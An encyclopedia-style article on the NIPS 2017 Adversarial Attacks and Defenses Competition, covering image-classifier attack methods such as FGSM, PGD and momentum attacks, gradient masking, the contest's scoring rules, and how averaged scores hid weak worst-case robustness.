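# The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition

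## Adversarial examples and the reason for a contest

The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition was a machine learning contest about images that fool classifiers. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain, a Google research group, ran it from July to October 2017 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. It was part of the first competition track at NIPS, a large machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. Teams submitted programs in three tracks. Two were for attacks, which altered photographs so that an unknown classifier would mislabel them, and one was for defenses, which were classifiers that had to label those photographs correctly. The winning defense labeled 95% of the altered images correctly, but within months, researchers who knew how it worked had reduced its accuracy to 0%.

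### Small changes, wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took correctly classified pictures and used a standard optimization routine to search for the smallest change that would make a neural network give a label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, an early deep network for the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, to label a series of pictures "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. Random noise was much less effective than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise so heavy that the digits were almost unreadable, but fell to 0% with much fainter adversarial changes.

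*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' report on the contest, counts an image as adversarial if someone altered it to fool a classifier, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. It makes sense to speak of a defense's accuracy on adversarial examples only under this definition.

"Slightly" needs a number. A digital photograph normally stores each pixel as three color values (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. The contest set a perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on that scale, and no color value could move by more than ε. With a bound of 16, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may end up anywhere from 234 to 255, because the scale stops there. Sixteen steps out of 255 is about 6% of the range. The technical name is an L-infinity bound,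 since it limits the largest single change:

$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x^{adv}_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{adv}$ is the altered one, and $i$ indexes the color values. The bound does not limit how many values change, and attackers usually change nearly all of them.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$ shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The bound $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the shift grows with $n$. In an invented example with 150,000 inputs, weights of average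 size 0.001 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum moves by 9, although no single input has changed noticeably.

A classifier's raw output is a list of scores, one for each class it knows. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training relies on a loss $J(x,y)$, usually $-\log p_y$, which is small when the model gives the true label $y$ a high probability. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker raises the loss for the true label. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and lowers the loss for that one. Targeted attacks are harder, for the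 plain reason that nearly all mistakes count as failures.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J$, gives for each color value the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same 2014 paper, keeps only the sign:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

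The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every color value by ε, the largest change allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss. If ε is 16, a red value of 120 becomes 136 or 104. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible attack within that limit.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

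$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Each step starts from the current image and moves every color value slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Clipping then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used steps of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale, with 20 steps when ε was 16. To make either method targeted, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and the plus sign with a minus sign.

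Projected gradient descent (PGD) is I-FGSM from a random starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad \text{each } u_i \text{ random in } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

after which every step is the I-FGSM step above. The random start takes the search away from the immediate surroundings of the original image, where the gradient can mislead. The attack goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry's group. Kurakin and colleagues grumble in the contest report that the name is confusing, since it already belongs to a general optimization method and I-FGSM projects in just the same way. The name stuck all the same, and PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in late 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

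### Why attacks transfer

All three formulas need the gradient, and therefore the model, but attackers in the contest did not have the models they were trying to fool. Transferability made the attack tracks possible, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this from the beginning, both between networks of different design and between networks with no training images in common. The transfer rates in their digit experiments were often modest. Examples made for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% on a somewhat smaller one, while stronger random noise caused no errors.

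Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks being nearly linear around an ordinary image and learning similar weights when trained for the same task, so that a perturbation direction that fools one also fools the rest. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabeled an adversarial digit, the linear classifier picked the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a much less linear model. These results fit the explanation, but a later and more direct measurement does not, which leaves the linear account in doubt even though transfer itself is well established. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

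For a contestant in 2017 the practical trouble was that the strongest attacks transferred badly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, built adversarial examples on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, and tried them on that source model and on others that had played no part in building them. Their success rates, in percent, were:

| Model under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM |
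|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source model) | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 |

I-FGSM always fooled the source model, but the one-step attack usually did better on other models. There were exceptions on Inception v3, for example, where I-FGSM did slightly better when the source was Inception v4 (35.8% against 32.7%) or Inception ResNet v2 (37.8% against 32.6%).

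The gap in transfer rates between FGSM and I-FGSM also depends on how one counts errors. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Of the images that fooled the source copy, 56% also fooled the other copy under FGSM, 46% under I-FGSM, and 13% under an iterative attack that aims at the class the model rates least likely. But when they counted errors over all the altered images, the rates were almost equal, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM. That count includes images the model would have got wrong anyway, and Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of clean images. When they counted an error only if the true label was missing from the model's top five predictions, the rates were 28% for FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM.

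The 2016 paper suggests only that iterative attacks may transfer poorly because they overfit to the source model, and it does not investigate this further. Dong and colleagues develop the same idea more fully. In their account, FGSM relies on a linear approximation over too long a step and "underfits" the source model, whereas I-FGSM greedily follows small local variations in that model's loss and ends at a point that fools that model but few others. This explanation is plausible, and it led them to add momentum to the iterative steps, which won them both attack tracks.

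### What the attacker knows

An attacker's options depend on what they know and what they can access. An oblivious attacker, who knows the least, attacks the underlying classifier without knowing that it has a defense. For example, if the defense is a filter in front of Inception v3, the attacker targets Inception v3 as if the filter weren't there.

A transfer attacker works on their own source models and sends no queries to the unseen target. How much they know about the defense varies. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines a transfer attacker who knows the target's design and how it was trained, and lacks only the weights and the random choices made in training. The contest organizers' looser definition allows for limited knowledge or none.

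A black-box attacker with query access can feed images to the target model and see its outputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can train a substitute model on those labels and attack the substitute. A white-box attacker has the target model, including its weights, and computes the gradient directly.

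An adaptive attack has no fixed place on this scale. An attack is adaptive if someone designed it against a particular defense, knowing how that defense works, and this does not require the weights. For example, someone who knows that a defense randomly resizes each image can build examples that survive resizing using only other models. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive. A person can have every weight of a defended model, run ordinary I-FGSM on it, fail because the gradient is useless, and report that the defense is robust. Once researchers began examining the winning entries, they disagreed about which of these attackers a defense ought to withstand.

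### Ensemble adversarial training and gradient masking

The most obvious defense is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model their correct labels. Kurakin and colleagues applied this at ImageNet scale in 2016, using one-step attacks because they take little compute. At a perturbation bound of 16, accuracy on one-step adversarial examples rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Iterative attacks still worked, and the one that targets the least likely class reduced accuracy to 1.5%. But these attacks transferred poorly between models, which Kurakin and colleagues thought gave the model indirect protection from anyone without access to it.

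Tramèr and colleagues found that this confidence was misplaced. They attacked the same model with one-step examples made from its own gradient and got 26.6% errors. With one-step examples made on a different network, an ordinary Inception v4, they got 36.3%. The model's own gradient should have produced the stronger attack. The explanation is that a model can learn to score well on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can curve near each training image so that the gradient there is no longer useful to an attacker. In the second case, the one-step attack produces harmless examples, which the model labels correctly.

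Adversarial training had made the model's gradient a much less reliable guide for one-step attacks. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack could reach, but on the adversarially trained model it achieved only 7%. The strongest evidence came from adding a small random step before the gradient step, within the same total bound, which raised the trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps in a row raised it to only 58.3%, so very close to the image, a random direction helped the attacker more than the model's gradient did.

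In gradient masking, a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient may not exist (some operations have no derivative), may be zero almost everywhere, or may point the wrong way. The boundaries between classes stay roughly where they were, so an attacker who finds them by other means, for instance on an undefended model, can still cross them. A masked model looks strong against attacks that use its own gradients, which is the test its makers are most likely to run.

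Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples from several other, fixed models as well as on its own. Training does not change the fixed models' gradients, so the model can do well on their examples only by learning to resist them. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial, and their source changed at random from batch to batch. For the largest model, an Inception ResNet v2, the fixed sources were ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. The test used attacks from three held-out models. Under the worst of these attacks, the error rate was 44.4% for an undefended Inception ResNet v2, 34.5% for a version with plain adversarial training, and 27.0% for the ensemble version. On clean images, the ensemble version's error rate was 20.2%, compared with 19.6% for the undefended network.

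The paper acknowledged limits to this protection. White-box attacks that were iterative or began with a random step worked about as well as they had on the older model. The paper's theorem bounds the error only against future attackers that are not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training. Among the transferred attacks tested, FGSM attacks did the most damage because iterative attacks transferred poorly. If someone found an iterative attack that transferred well, these results would no longer reflect the danger.

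Even so, it was the strongest public ImageNet defense of its time. The organizers entered the Inception ResNet v2 version as a baseline, and it finished first of 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. Its authors then released the weights. Most of the top defenses in the final round built on them, and attackers could now also use the model to craft adversarial examples.

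### The case for independent attackers

The contest was one of five that NIPS accepted from 23 proposals for its new competition track, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), and it had a session at the conference on December 8. Top teams could present their work, but there was no prize money. The stated aims were to speed up research on adversarial examples and to encourage new attacks and defenses. In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues also link the subject to AI safety, arguing that similar weaknesses could one day let someone take control of much more powerful systems.

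The three organizers mainly argued that defenses are hard to evaluate. In ordinary machine learning, the test images come from the same source as the training images, so measuring accuracy is straightforward. But an attacker chooses the inputs, and may choose them in a way nobody has tried. When researchers report that their defense survives attacks they prepared themselves, a reader cannot tell whether the defense is good or the researchers have not yet tried the right attack. New attacks raise a similar doubt, since the researchers may have beaten a poor implementation of the defense. The organizers had run into this problem themselves. Their 2016 model turned out to be less safe from outside attackers than they had reported, and Kurakin and Goodfellow helped write the correction about half a year later.

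The organizers therefore proposed that independent teams build the attacks and other teams build the defenses, with everyone having a reason to win. They thought this would imitate a real security problem much better than a defender's own tests, but conceded that it is "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof". A defense with a good score mostly withstood the attacks that a few dozen teams wrote that summer, but it might still fail against an attack that nobody entered, especially one by somebody who had studied the finished defense. A proof could rule out such attacks, but in 2017 such guarantees existed only for small perturbations of handwritten digits, and Tramèr and colleagues judged stronger ones out of reach at the scale of ImageNet.

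## Rules, scoring and final results

Teams submitted their attacks and defenses as code so that the organizers could run them against each other. The organizers ran every attack on the same photographs, then ran every defense on every altered photograph. There was no fixed test, so each program's score depended on which opposing programs other teams had entered.

### The images

Kurakin and colleagues required a problem large and hard enough to be interesting, existing classifiers that teams could start from, and images that nobody had used before, because people tune their methods to familiar test sets. ImageNet met the first two requirements but not the third, so the organizers collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's classes and had never appeared in a public dataset. They labeled the images with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000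 of the images at the start as a development set, and the organizers kept the other 5,000 secret for the final evaluation.

This procedure probably favored easy pictures, since a photograph that confuses classifiers is less likely to get a correct label and pass the check. Later tests support this. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) ran several classifiers on the 1,000 unaltered development images for *CAAD 2018*, which describes their entries in a successor contest with nearly the same rules. Inception v3 mislabeled 3.1% of these images, compared with about 22% of ordinary ImageNet test images. The defense that won in 2017 mislabeled 1.7%, and the runner-up 2.9%.

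If the secret images were about as easy as the public ones, the winning defense would have labeled about 98% of them correctly without any attack. Its final score was 95.3%, so under that assumption the attacks lowered its accuracy by only about three percentage points on average.

### Running every attack against every defense

A non-targeted attack received a set of images and a perturbation bound, and had to produce an altered version of each image. A targeted attack also received a target class for each image. A defense received altered images and had to assign a label to each. Attacks did not receive the true labels, so an attack that worked by raising the loss for the true label had to guess it. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, used his own classifier to guess the label. The images were easy to classify, so the guess would seldom have been wrong.

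Each round of evaluation went through the same steps:

1. The organizers split the images into batches of 100, which made 50 batches in the final.
2. They drew a perturbation bound for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. All attacks worked under the same bound on a given batch.
3. They ran every attack on every batch.
4. They projected the results back into the bound.
5. They ran every defense on every altered batch.
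6. They worked out which programs had handled all of their inputs, and computed the scores.

The projection was the same clipping that I-FGSM applies after each step. With a bound of 16, if an attack changed a red value from 120 to 150, the projection reduced it to 136. Participants therefore gained nothing by exceeding the limit, and small rounding errors did not disqualify them.

The rules, as Sharma and colleagues restate them, allowed the bound to be any whole number from 4 to 16, so teams had to prepare for more bounds than the organizers' procedure used. The organizers drew from only four equally likely values, so about half of the batches would have had a bound of 8 or less. These smaller bounds helped the defenses somewhat. Huang found that his non-targeted attack did about as well at 12 as at 16, but somewhat worse at the smaller bounds. The final scores therefore average over easy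 and hard conditions and are not directly comparable with a result at a bound of 16 alone.

Every program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images on a machine with 24 GB of memory and an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. The limit included the time needed to load the program and its models. If a program ran over, the organizers stopped it, gave it no points for that batch, and ran it on the next one.

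Some limit was unavoidable because the number of runs grows with the product of attacks and defenses. The organizers' figures for the final, 156 attacks, 107 defenses and 50 batches, give 834,600 separate runs of a defense on a batch. The organizers had 100 virtual machines on Google Cloud, each of which ran one program on one batch at a time. If every defense had used its full 500 seconds, the runs would have taken about 48 days. At 100 seconds a batch, which is closer to what the leading defenses needed, they would have taken just under ten. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, notes by toshi-k, who placed fifth in the non-targeted track, cites a final leaderboard of November 14, about six weeks after the deadline.

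Running participants' code was also a security risk, so the organizers put each submission in a Docker container, a sealed software environment that isolated it from their own systems and the outside world. Attack programs generated their images before any defense ran, so they could not test images against a defense and check the labels it returned.

The time limit of five seconds an image mainly constrained the attackers. Four of the top five non-targeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds for a typical batch, while the top five defenses took between 51 and 129, well within the limit. An attack that computes gradients on several source models has to trade the number of models against the number of steps. toshi-k used three source models and stopped at 15 steps "to finish attacking in time", and thought that more models or more steps would easily have made the attack stronger. An attacker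 outside the contest could spend minutes or hours on one image, so the limit gave the defenses an advantage that they would not have in practice.

### Three rehearsals and a final

Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it on July 4. Three optional development rounds followed, with deadlines on August 1, September 1 and September 15. The organizers ran these rounds like the final, but on the 1,000 public images, and they did not count toward the result. Final submissions were due on October 1.

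Development rounds scored each team's program against other teams' submissions, which a team could not do on its own. Kaggle's leaderboards showed every team's results and, evidently, run times. In *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, Akiba recalls that rivals noticed his team's attack before the contest ended because of its unusual run time. His team, iwiwi, from the company Preferred Networks, had trained a neural network to produce adversarial examples directly, and its program took 76 seconds for a typical batch. Rivals could reasonably conclude from this run time that iwiwi was not computing gradients step by step.

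The scores gave teams little feedback, though. An attacker who entered every round got three results before the final, each an average over all opponents, so teams had to do most of their tuning on their own machines against models they already had. Huang chose his step sizes and source models by trial and error on the development images. toshi-k built defenses partly to test attacks against them, and entered all three tracks, placing fifth, ninth and 23rd.

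The public models helped both sides. The organizers' ensemble adversarially trained baseline won the first development round in August with 95.3%, but scored 77.3% in the October final and ranked 56th. By then, attackers had improved and also had the baseline's weights. The images were different too, but that is unlikely to account for a fall of 18 points. The winning defense in the final also scored 95.3%, and because it faced stronger attacks, that score indicates a much better defense than the baseline's did in August.

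The rules also required teams to publish their code, according to Sharma and colleagues. Anyone could then download a winning defense and attack it with full knowledge of how it worked.

### Points, formulas and crashes

An attack got one point for every image on which it fooled a defense, counted separately for each defense. A defense got one point for every altered image that it labeled correctly. The organizers then divided each total by the number of trials, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

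Let $N$ be the number of images, $I_k$ the $k$-th image, $y_k$ its true label and $t_k$ its target class. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that counted and $D$ the set of defenses that counted. A square bracket is worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The score of a non-targeted attack $a$ was

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\,\big]$$

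For a targeted attack, only the chosen wrong label would do:

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k,t_k))= t_k\,\big]$$

The score of a defense $d$ was its accuracy on the output of all counted attacks, targeted and non-targeted together:

$$S(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))= y_k\,\big]$$

A targeted attack could therefore hurt a defense without helping itself. Suppose the target is "ostrich" and the defense labels a picture of a truck "goose". The attack scores nothing, but the defense still loses the point. Results from FatFingers, the team that placed third in the targeted track, suggest that this happened often. When the team built targeted attacks on single models and tried them on others, the attacks lowered the other models' accuracy but hardly ever produced the target label.

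Non-targeted attacks also earn points from a defense's ordinary mistakes. A program that returned every image unchanged would still score whenever the defense mislabeled the clean image. On images like those in the development set, its score would be about 2% or 3% against a good classifier, so an attack that scores in that range has essentially no effect.

A program that crashed or ran out of time got no points for the images it failed on. If an attack failed on even one input, the organizers also removed it from $A$, so that it no longer affected any defense's score. They likewise removed a defense from $D$ if it failed on any input. They did this to keep the contest purely about classification, so that an attacker could neither gain nor lose by making images that caused a defense to crash. As a result, a strong attack that ran over the time limit on a single batch of the final would have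 stopped counting against the defenses. This was a real possibility, since typical running times were as high as 497 seconds, close to the limit.

We can calculate how many programs the organizers removed because Kurakin and colleagues list both the final scores and the points behind them. Dividing points by score gives the number of trials, and each counted opponent accounts for 5,000 of them, one per image. The winning defense earned 691,044 points for a score of 0.953164, which implies 725,000 trials and 145 counted attacks. The winning non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points for a score of 0.781644, which implies 525,000 trials and 105 counted defenses. The targeted scores give the same number of defenses. The final field had 156 attacks (91 non-targeted and 65 targeted) and 107 defenses, so on this arithmetic the organizers removed 11 attacks and two defenses. In its chapter of the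 contest report, the runner-up defense team gives the number of attacks it faced as 156, which must be the number of entries.

### The final standings

Team TSAIL, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. Its defense removed perturbations with a trained denoiser before classifying the image. The runner-up, iyswim, resized and padded each image at random. These are the top five defenses, followed by two others that are useful for comparison, as Kurakin and colleagues report them:

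| Rank | Defense | Average score (%) | Worst-case score (%) | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 | 17 |
| 56 | Best baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 17 |

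TSAIL finished 21,489 points ahead of iyswim. A single attack was worth at most 5,000 points, so closing the gap would have taken at least five more attacks. Only 3,079 points separated third place from fifth, so one more attack in the pool could have changed the order of those three teams.

In the non-targeted track, most leading teams took many gradient steps on several source models at once, and iwiwi was the exception:

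| Rank | Non-targeted attack | Average score (%) | Worst-case score (%) | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2 | 13.6 | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7 | 34.1 | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 77.4 | 27.2 | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9 | 13.5 | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6 | 33.2 | 448 |
| 44 | Best baseline (FGSM) | 34.6 | 1.7 | 17 |

TSAIL won the track with a momentum-based attack, beating Sangxia, Huang's one-man team, by 2,514 points out of 525,000. The margin was about half the points available against a single defense, so one more defense that resisted TSAIL's attack much better than Sangxia's would have reversed the result. These scores alone are therefore weak evidence that TSAIL's attack was better.

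The targeted scores were much lower:

| Rank | Targeted attack | Average score (%) | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 40.2 | 392 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 36.9 | 414 |
| 3 | FatFingers | 36.8 | 493 |
| 4 | Anil Thomas | 36.5 | 495 |
| 5 | WNP | 34.8 | 487 |
| 24 | Best baseline (iterative, 20 steps) | 20.0 | 127 |

Even TSAIL's winning score of 40% overstates how well its targeted attack transferred to unfamiliar models. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted experiments, so it aimed at a few public models that defenders were likely to use. Sangxia and FatFingers also found that targeted attacks hardly worked on unfamiliar models. The targeted scores therefore largely measure how many defenses relied on models the attackers already had. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of 0, meaning that at least one defense never assigned the target label to any of the attack's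 5,000 images.

### Average and worst case

Kurakin and colleagues computed the worst-case scores after the contest, and they did not affect the ranking. For a defense, the worst-case score is its accuracy against whichever attack did best against it:

$$W(d)=\frac{1}{N}\min_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))= y_k\,\big]$$

An attack's worst-case score is its success rate against the defense that resisted it best. The formula is the same as for defenses, except that it takes the minimum over defenses and counts wrong labels.

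TSAIL's winning defense classified 95.3% of images correctly on average, but only 11.8% against one attack, which fooled it on 4,408 of the 5,000 images. The team that wrote the attack could not query the defense, and the attack had to run within five seconds per image. The defense therefore failed badly during the contest, well before anyone attacked it with knowledge of how it worked.

A failure of this size barely changes a defense's average score, because each of the 145 attacks can move it by at most 0.69 percentage points. Without the attack that was most effective against it, TSAIL's defense would have scored 690,452 out of 720,000, or 95.9%, about 0.6 percentage points higher than its actual score.

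Rafael Moraes's defense placed 24th but had the best worst-case score of any defense, correctly labeling 53.6% of the images against the attack that hurt it most. On average it was 8.1 points behind TSAIL, but in the worst case it was 41.7 points ahead. Which defense is better depends on how often an attacker uses the best attack available. The two would score about the same if each faced its most damaging attack on one image in six and the contest's usual mixture of attacks on the rest. In the contest each attack accounted for one image in 145, but someone determined to fool a classifier would use the best attack every time.

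Moraes's worst-case score of 53.6% also needs some caution. The program took 17 seconds for a typical batch, the same as the baseline, so it was probably a fairly light system. It may have been harder to fool, but it may also have differed from the models that attackers used as sources, in which case no one had really aimed at it. The worst case over the attacks in the pool can overestimate, but not underestimate, how well a defense would do against the best possible attack. By contrast, the baseline's weights were public and leading attackers used it as a source model. Its worst-case score was 1.9%.

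The attacks have a similar spread. TSAIL's winning attack succeeded on 13.6% of the images against the defense that resisted it best. Sangxia's attack scored half a percentage point lower on average but was more dependable in the worst case, where it succeeded on 34.1% of the images, the highest such score of any non-targeted attack. The FGSM baseline's worst-case score of 1.7% is about what unaltered images would produce, so it had practically no effect against at least one defense.

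### How weak attacks raise the average

Most attacks were much weaker than the leaders. The FGSM baseline, by then almost three years old, placed 44th of 91 submissions in the non-targeted track, so roughly half of the entries did worse than the simplest method in the field. Scores began to fall high up the ranking. CLIST, a website that collects contest results, lists the winning non-targeted attack at 0.78, the 14th-placed at 0.59 and the 17th-placed at 0.48. In the defense track, the 25th-placed entry still scored 0.87.

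The targeted attacks added to the effect. They made up 65 of the 156 attacks and counted in full toward every defense's score, although they were designed to produce a specific wrong label. A targeted attack that misses its target may push the image into another wrong class or leave it correctly classified. If the image is still classified correctly, the defense gets the same point it would get for resisting the winning non-targeted attack.

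An invented example makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a defense labels 98% of clean images correctly, and that 135 of the 145 attacks have no effect on it at all. The other ten attacks each bring it down to 20%. Its average is

$$\frac{135 \times 98 + 10 \times 20}{145} \approx 92.6\%$$

which would have been enough for second place. This defense fails against every attack that is any good, and the score doesn't show it.

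TSAIL's actual figures were close to this pattern. Its defense made 33,956 errors in 725,000 trials, and the worst attack alone caused 13% of them. An attack had to cause at least 2,500 errors to fool the defense on half of the images, and the errors left after the worst attack were enough for only 11 more such attacks. So at most 12 of the 145 attacks brought the winning defense below 50% accuracy.

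Sangxia's attack fooled every counted defense on at least 34.1% of the images, and toshi_k's on at least 33.2%. If TSAIL's defense and the five leading attacks were all counted, the attacks' worst-case scores set a minimum on the errors they caused it. Excluding those five, and the worst attack if it was not among them, the remaining attacks then fooled TSAIL's defense on at most 3.6% of their images on average. Its error rate on clean development images was 1.7%, so most attacks caused it hardly more errors than clean images did.

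Scoring by the average also affected which defenses made sense to build. Suppose a team made its classifier perfectly robust to the strongest attack but lost one percentage point of accuracy on everything else. Its average score would fall, because one attack can add at most 0.69 points. A rational contestant would protect accuracy on clean and lightly altered images and accept very low accuracy against one or two attacks. The ranking favored such defenses whether or not any team reasoned this way.

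The average still measures how a defense does against a random entrant's attack. TSAIL's defense had an average error rate of 4.7%, compared with 22.7% for the baseline. That difference would matter to a service that mostly faced copies of published attacks. But the average is little help in predicting how a defense would do against a determined attacker, who does not pick a method at random.

### Other ways to weigh the opponents

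Kurakin also helped organize the next contest in the series, held in 2018, which used different scoring. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*. Only the five best attacks counted toward a defense's score, so having many weak attacks in the contest could no longer improve anyone's result. For each image, the organizers took the smallest perturbation with which any of the five had fooled the defense, and the defense's score was the median of these sizes.

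Taking the best attack separately for each image is also stricter than the worst-case score of 2017, which takes one attack and holds it fixed for all images. In the terms of the 2017 contest,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\big[\,d(a(I_k))= y_k\,\big]\;\le\; W(d)$$

A defense may classify an image correctly under the single most effective attack but misclassify it under another. If an attacker could choose among the 145 attacks for each image, TSAIL's defense would therefore have scored at most 11.8%, and probably less.

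The 2018 contest also let attackers query the defense up to 1,000 times per image and see the label it gave. Brendel and colleagues explain the change by noting that attackers in 2017 had to devise generic adversarial examples for as many models as possible, and they call defending against those "much simpler" than defending against attacks made for one particular model. This is a second reason for a high score in 2017, besides the averaging, because even the strongest entrants had not aimed at the finished defense they met in the final.

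One participant had already tried a different weighting on the 2017 results, in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a link more weight if it comes from a highly ranked page. In a contest like this one, the same method gives an attack more credit for fooling a strong defense, meaning one that withstands strong attacks. The weights for attacks and defenses depend on each other, so one can compute them by starting with equal weights and updating both sets until they stop changing.

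Akiba reports that his team, iwiwi, which placed fourth, came first among the attacks on this measure. He takes this as a sign that its attack was especially effective against the top defenses, and suspects the reason was that it was so unlike the others. He has an interest in the result and gives neither the formula nor the size of the lead, but the claim is plausible. In the official ranking iwiwi finished 6,648 points behind TSAIL, the equivalent of one and a third defenses out of 105, so a modest change in the weights could have put it ahead. Its low worst-case score of 13.5% is consistent with his claim, because that score depends on a single defense, which may not have been one of the top ones.

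## The momentum iterative attack that won both attack tracks

TSAIL's entries in both attack tracks used the same basic algorithm, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It differs from I-FGSM only in that each step follows a running total of the gradients so far, rather than just the gradient at the current image.

The team thought FGSM underfit the source model and I-FGSM overfit it, and they wanted an attack that did neither. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a classifier, where the source models are like the training data and transfer to an unseen model is like accuracy on new images. Momentum is commonly used in training to smooth the updates and carry them past poor local solutions, so they expected it to help with attacks too.

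One of their experiments supports the claim about underfitting. They attacked Inception v3 with bounds from 1 to 40. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM soon reached 100% success, but FGSM's success rate fell once the bound was large, even though a larger bound lets an attacker change the image more. The linear approximation behind FGSM becomes inaccurate over such a long step.

### The update rule

The attack starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty running total, $g_0 = 0$. The attacker chooses the number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$, which sets how much of the old total survives each step. Every step then has three parts:

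1. Compute the gradient at the current image and divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{d_t}{\sum_i |d_{t,i}|} \qquad\text{where } d_t = \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

2. Multiply the old running total by the decay factor and add the new gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \hat g_t$$

3. Move every color value by $\epsilon/T$ in the direction given by the sign of the running total:

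$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\epsilon}{T}\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The attack takes $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$, which cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$, so the image stays within the bound and the program only has to keep the values between 0 and 255. With $\mu = 0$ the method is ordinary I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ the running total is the sum of all the gradients. Dong and colleagues often used a model's prediction for the clean image as the true label $y$.

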